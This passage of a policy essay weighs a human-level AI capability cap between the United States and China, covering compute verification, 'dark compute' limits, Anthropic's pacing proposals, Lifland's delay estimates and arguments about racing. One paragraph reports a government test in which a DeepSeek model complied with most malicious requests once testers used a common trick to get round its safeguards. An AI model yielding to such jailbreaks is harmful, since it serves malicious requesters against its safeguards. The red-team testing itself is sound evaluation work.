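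Ordinary efficiency research would prepare both sides to break the cap. The cap would allow a developer to find ways to run a human-level model on a tenth of the compute, but many of the same methods could be used to build a more capable one. As this research progressed, a government would need less time to exceed the cap once it decided to. Companies might also break the cap without their government's approval, since a small advantage over a domestic competitor can be worth a lot of money.

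### Whether rivals could tell

A cap on AI is harder to check than a limit on missiles. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so mixed that inspectors would have to see too many secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce visible differences between military and civilian systems. Such a cartel alone would not enforce a human-level cap, since a civilian laboratory could break the cap too.

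Brundage is more hopeful about the largest systems. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so inspectors who know where the advanced chips are can ask each owner to account for how it used them. The aim is to keep the unexplained remainder, called "dark compute", small. Special hardware could confirm that a system is unchanged, without revealing how it works, and countries could make access to new chips depend on passing inspections. Brundage thinks outside observation alone, such as satellite images, is unlikely to be enough.

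An acceptable level of dark compute has to be a number of chips, not a percentage. Five per cent of American AI compute at the end of 2025 was about 720,000 H100-equivalents, more than SpaceXAI used in total. Five per cent of China's was about 100,000, roughly one large Chinese data centre. If the limit were 100,000 for both countries, inspectors would have to account for 95 per cent of China's compute but 99.3 per cent of America's. The limit would also have to fall over time, because better software would let the same hidden chips train better models.

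Outside estimates are far less accurate than this today. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips alone is more than ten times the limit. A reliable cap would probably have to begin with both countries declaring their chips and letting inspectors count them. This would require China to admit to smuggling and the United States to open far more buildings to inspectors.

Inspectors could also watch the laboratories. In his September essay, Amodei proposes that every leading AI company give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has committed to doing this. These evaluators would have a good chance of noticing a model above the cap, but so far the arrangement covers no Chinese company. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification methods now, before there is an agreement to verify. That seems sensible, because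 governments took years to work out how to verify nuclear treaties.

### Whether to spend a lead on safety

AI companies and their critics are currently arguing about how fast to proceed with AI that has no cap. Anthropic's 2028 paper, published in May 2026, argues that democracies should extend their lead. It predicts that American AI will be 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 if the United States closes the gaps in its export controls and stops Chinese labs from copying its models. Otherwise, it predicts that the two countries will be nearly level and that companies in both will feel pressure to release models without enough testing.

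Anthropic supports this with evidence that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. By its account, only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of last year. An American government test found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic also says talks with China on safety will be most productive if the United States has a large lead.

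The formula s = Δ/e partly supports Anthropic. A leader that is further ahead has more room to be careful, provided that it uses its lead that way. The theory of preventive war points the other way, since a large and growing American lead would give China a reason for sabotage and less to lose by breaking an agreement. Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether China could trust the United States not to exploit its lead, and the paper's plan for democracies to set the rules gives China little reassurance.

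Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants to use some of the lead to go more slowly. He argues in the September essay that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risks. The follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes laws that include a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much stronger model could help build its successors. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build such AI first.

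*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also put off the main training of its next model from November to January. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). On those figures, six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China.

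The benefit may be much smaller than that suggests. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a model in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's research continues during it. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate, but if it is roughly right, Anthropic is also giving up only a few days of its lead. The waiting periods postpone dangerous capabilities for longer, according to Lifland's medians.

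| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If China still insisted on racing, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need well-resourced labs in several countries to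 agree to it.

Some critics distrust the people making these proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, but objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front to set a good example, because it also encourages everyone else to go faster. Amodei admits this tension but believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

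The leader would lose much less by being cautious under a cap. In an uncapped race, a company that stops training loses ground to every rival that continues. Under a cap, rivals can match the leader's AI in quality but can't surpass it, and the leader can use its idle training chips to run more AI workers. Delay would still slow the leader's progress in efficiency, which matters but is easier to recover from.

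The more basic disagreement is whether the United States should race at all. Mateusz separates the case for racing into four claims: that some AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, that American dominance would be good, that the United States can build such AI soon enough, and that racing is still its best choice after rivals react. Advocates usually argue only for the last claim and assume the others. A cap weakens the first and third claims most directly, and the fourth depends on them.

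Mateusz also cites *The Manhattan Trap*, a report by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, which uses the case for racing as a case against it. If the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and states know it, then a race gives the likely loser a reason to attack and both sides a reason to neglect safety. If there is no such advantage, the two could finish the race better armed and more hostile, with neither able to dominate. Mateusz found in early 2025 that China's leaders seemed mostly interested in particular uses of AI and had not said whether they wanted AI that could dominate the world. An American project to build it might persuade them that they needed their own.
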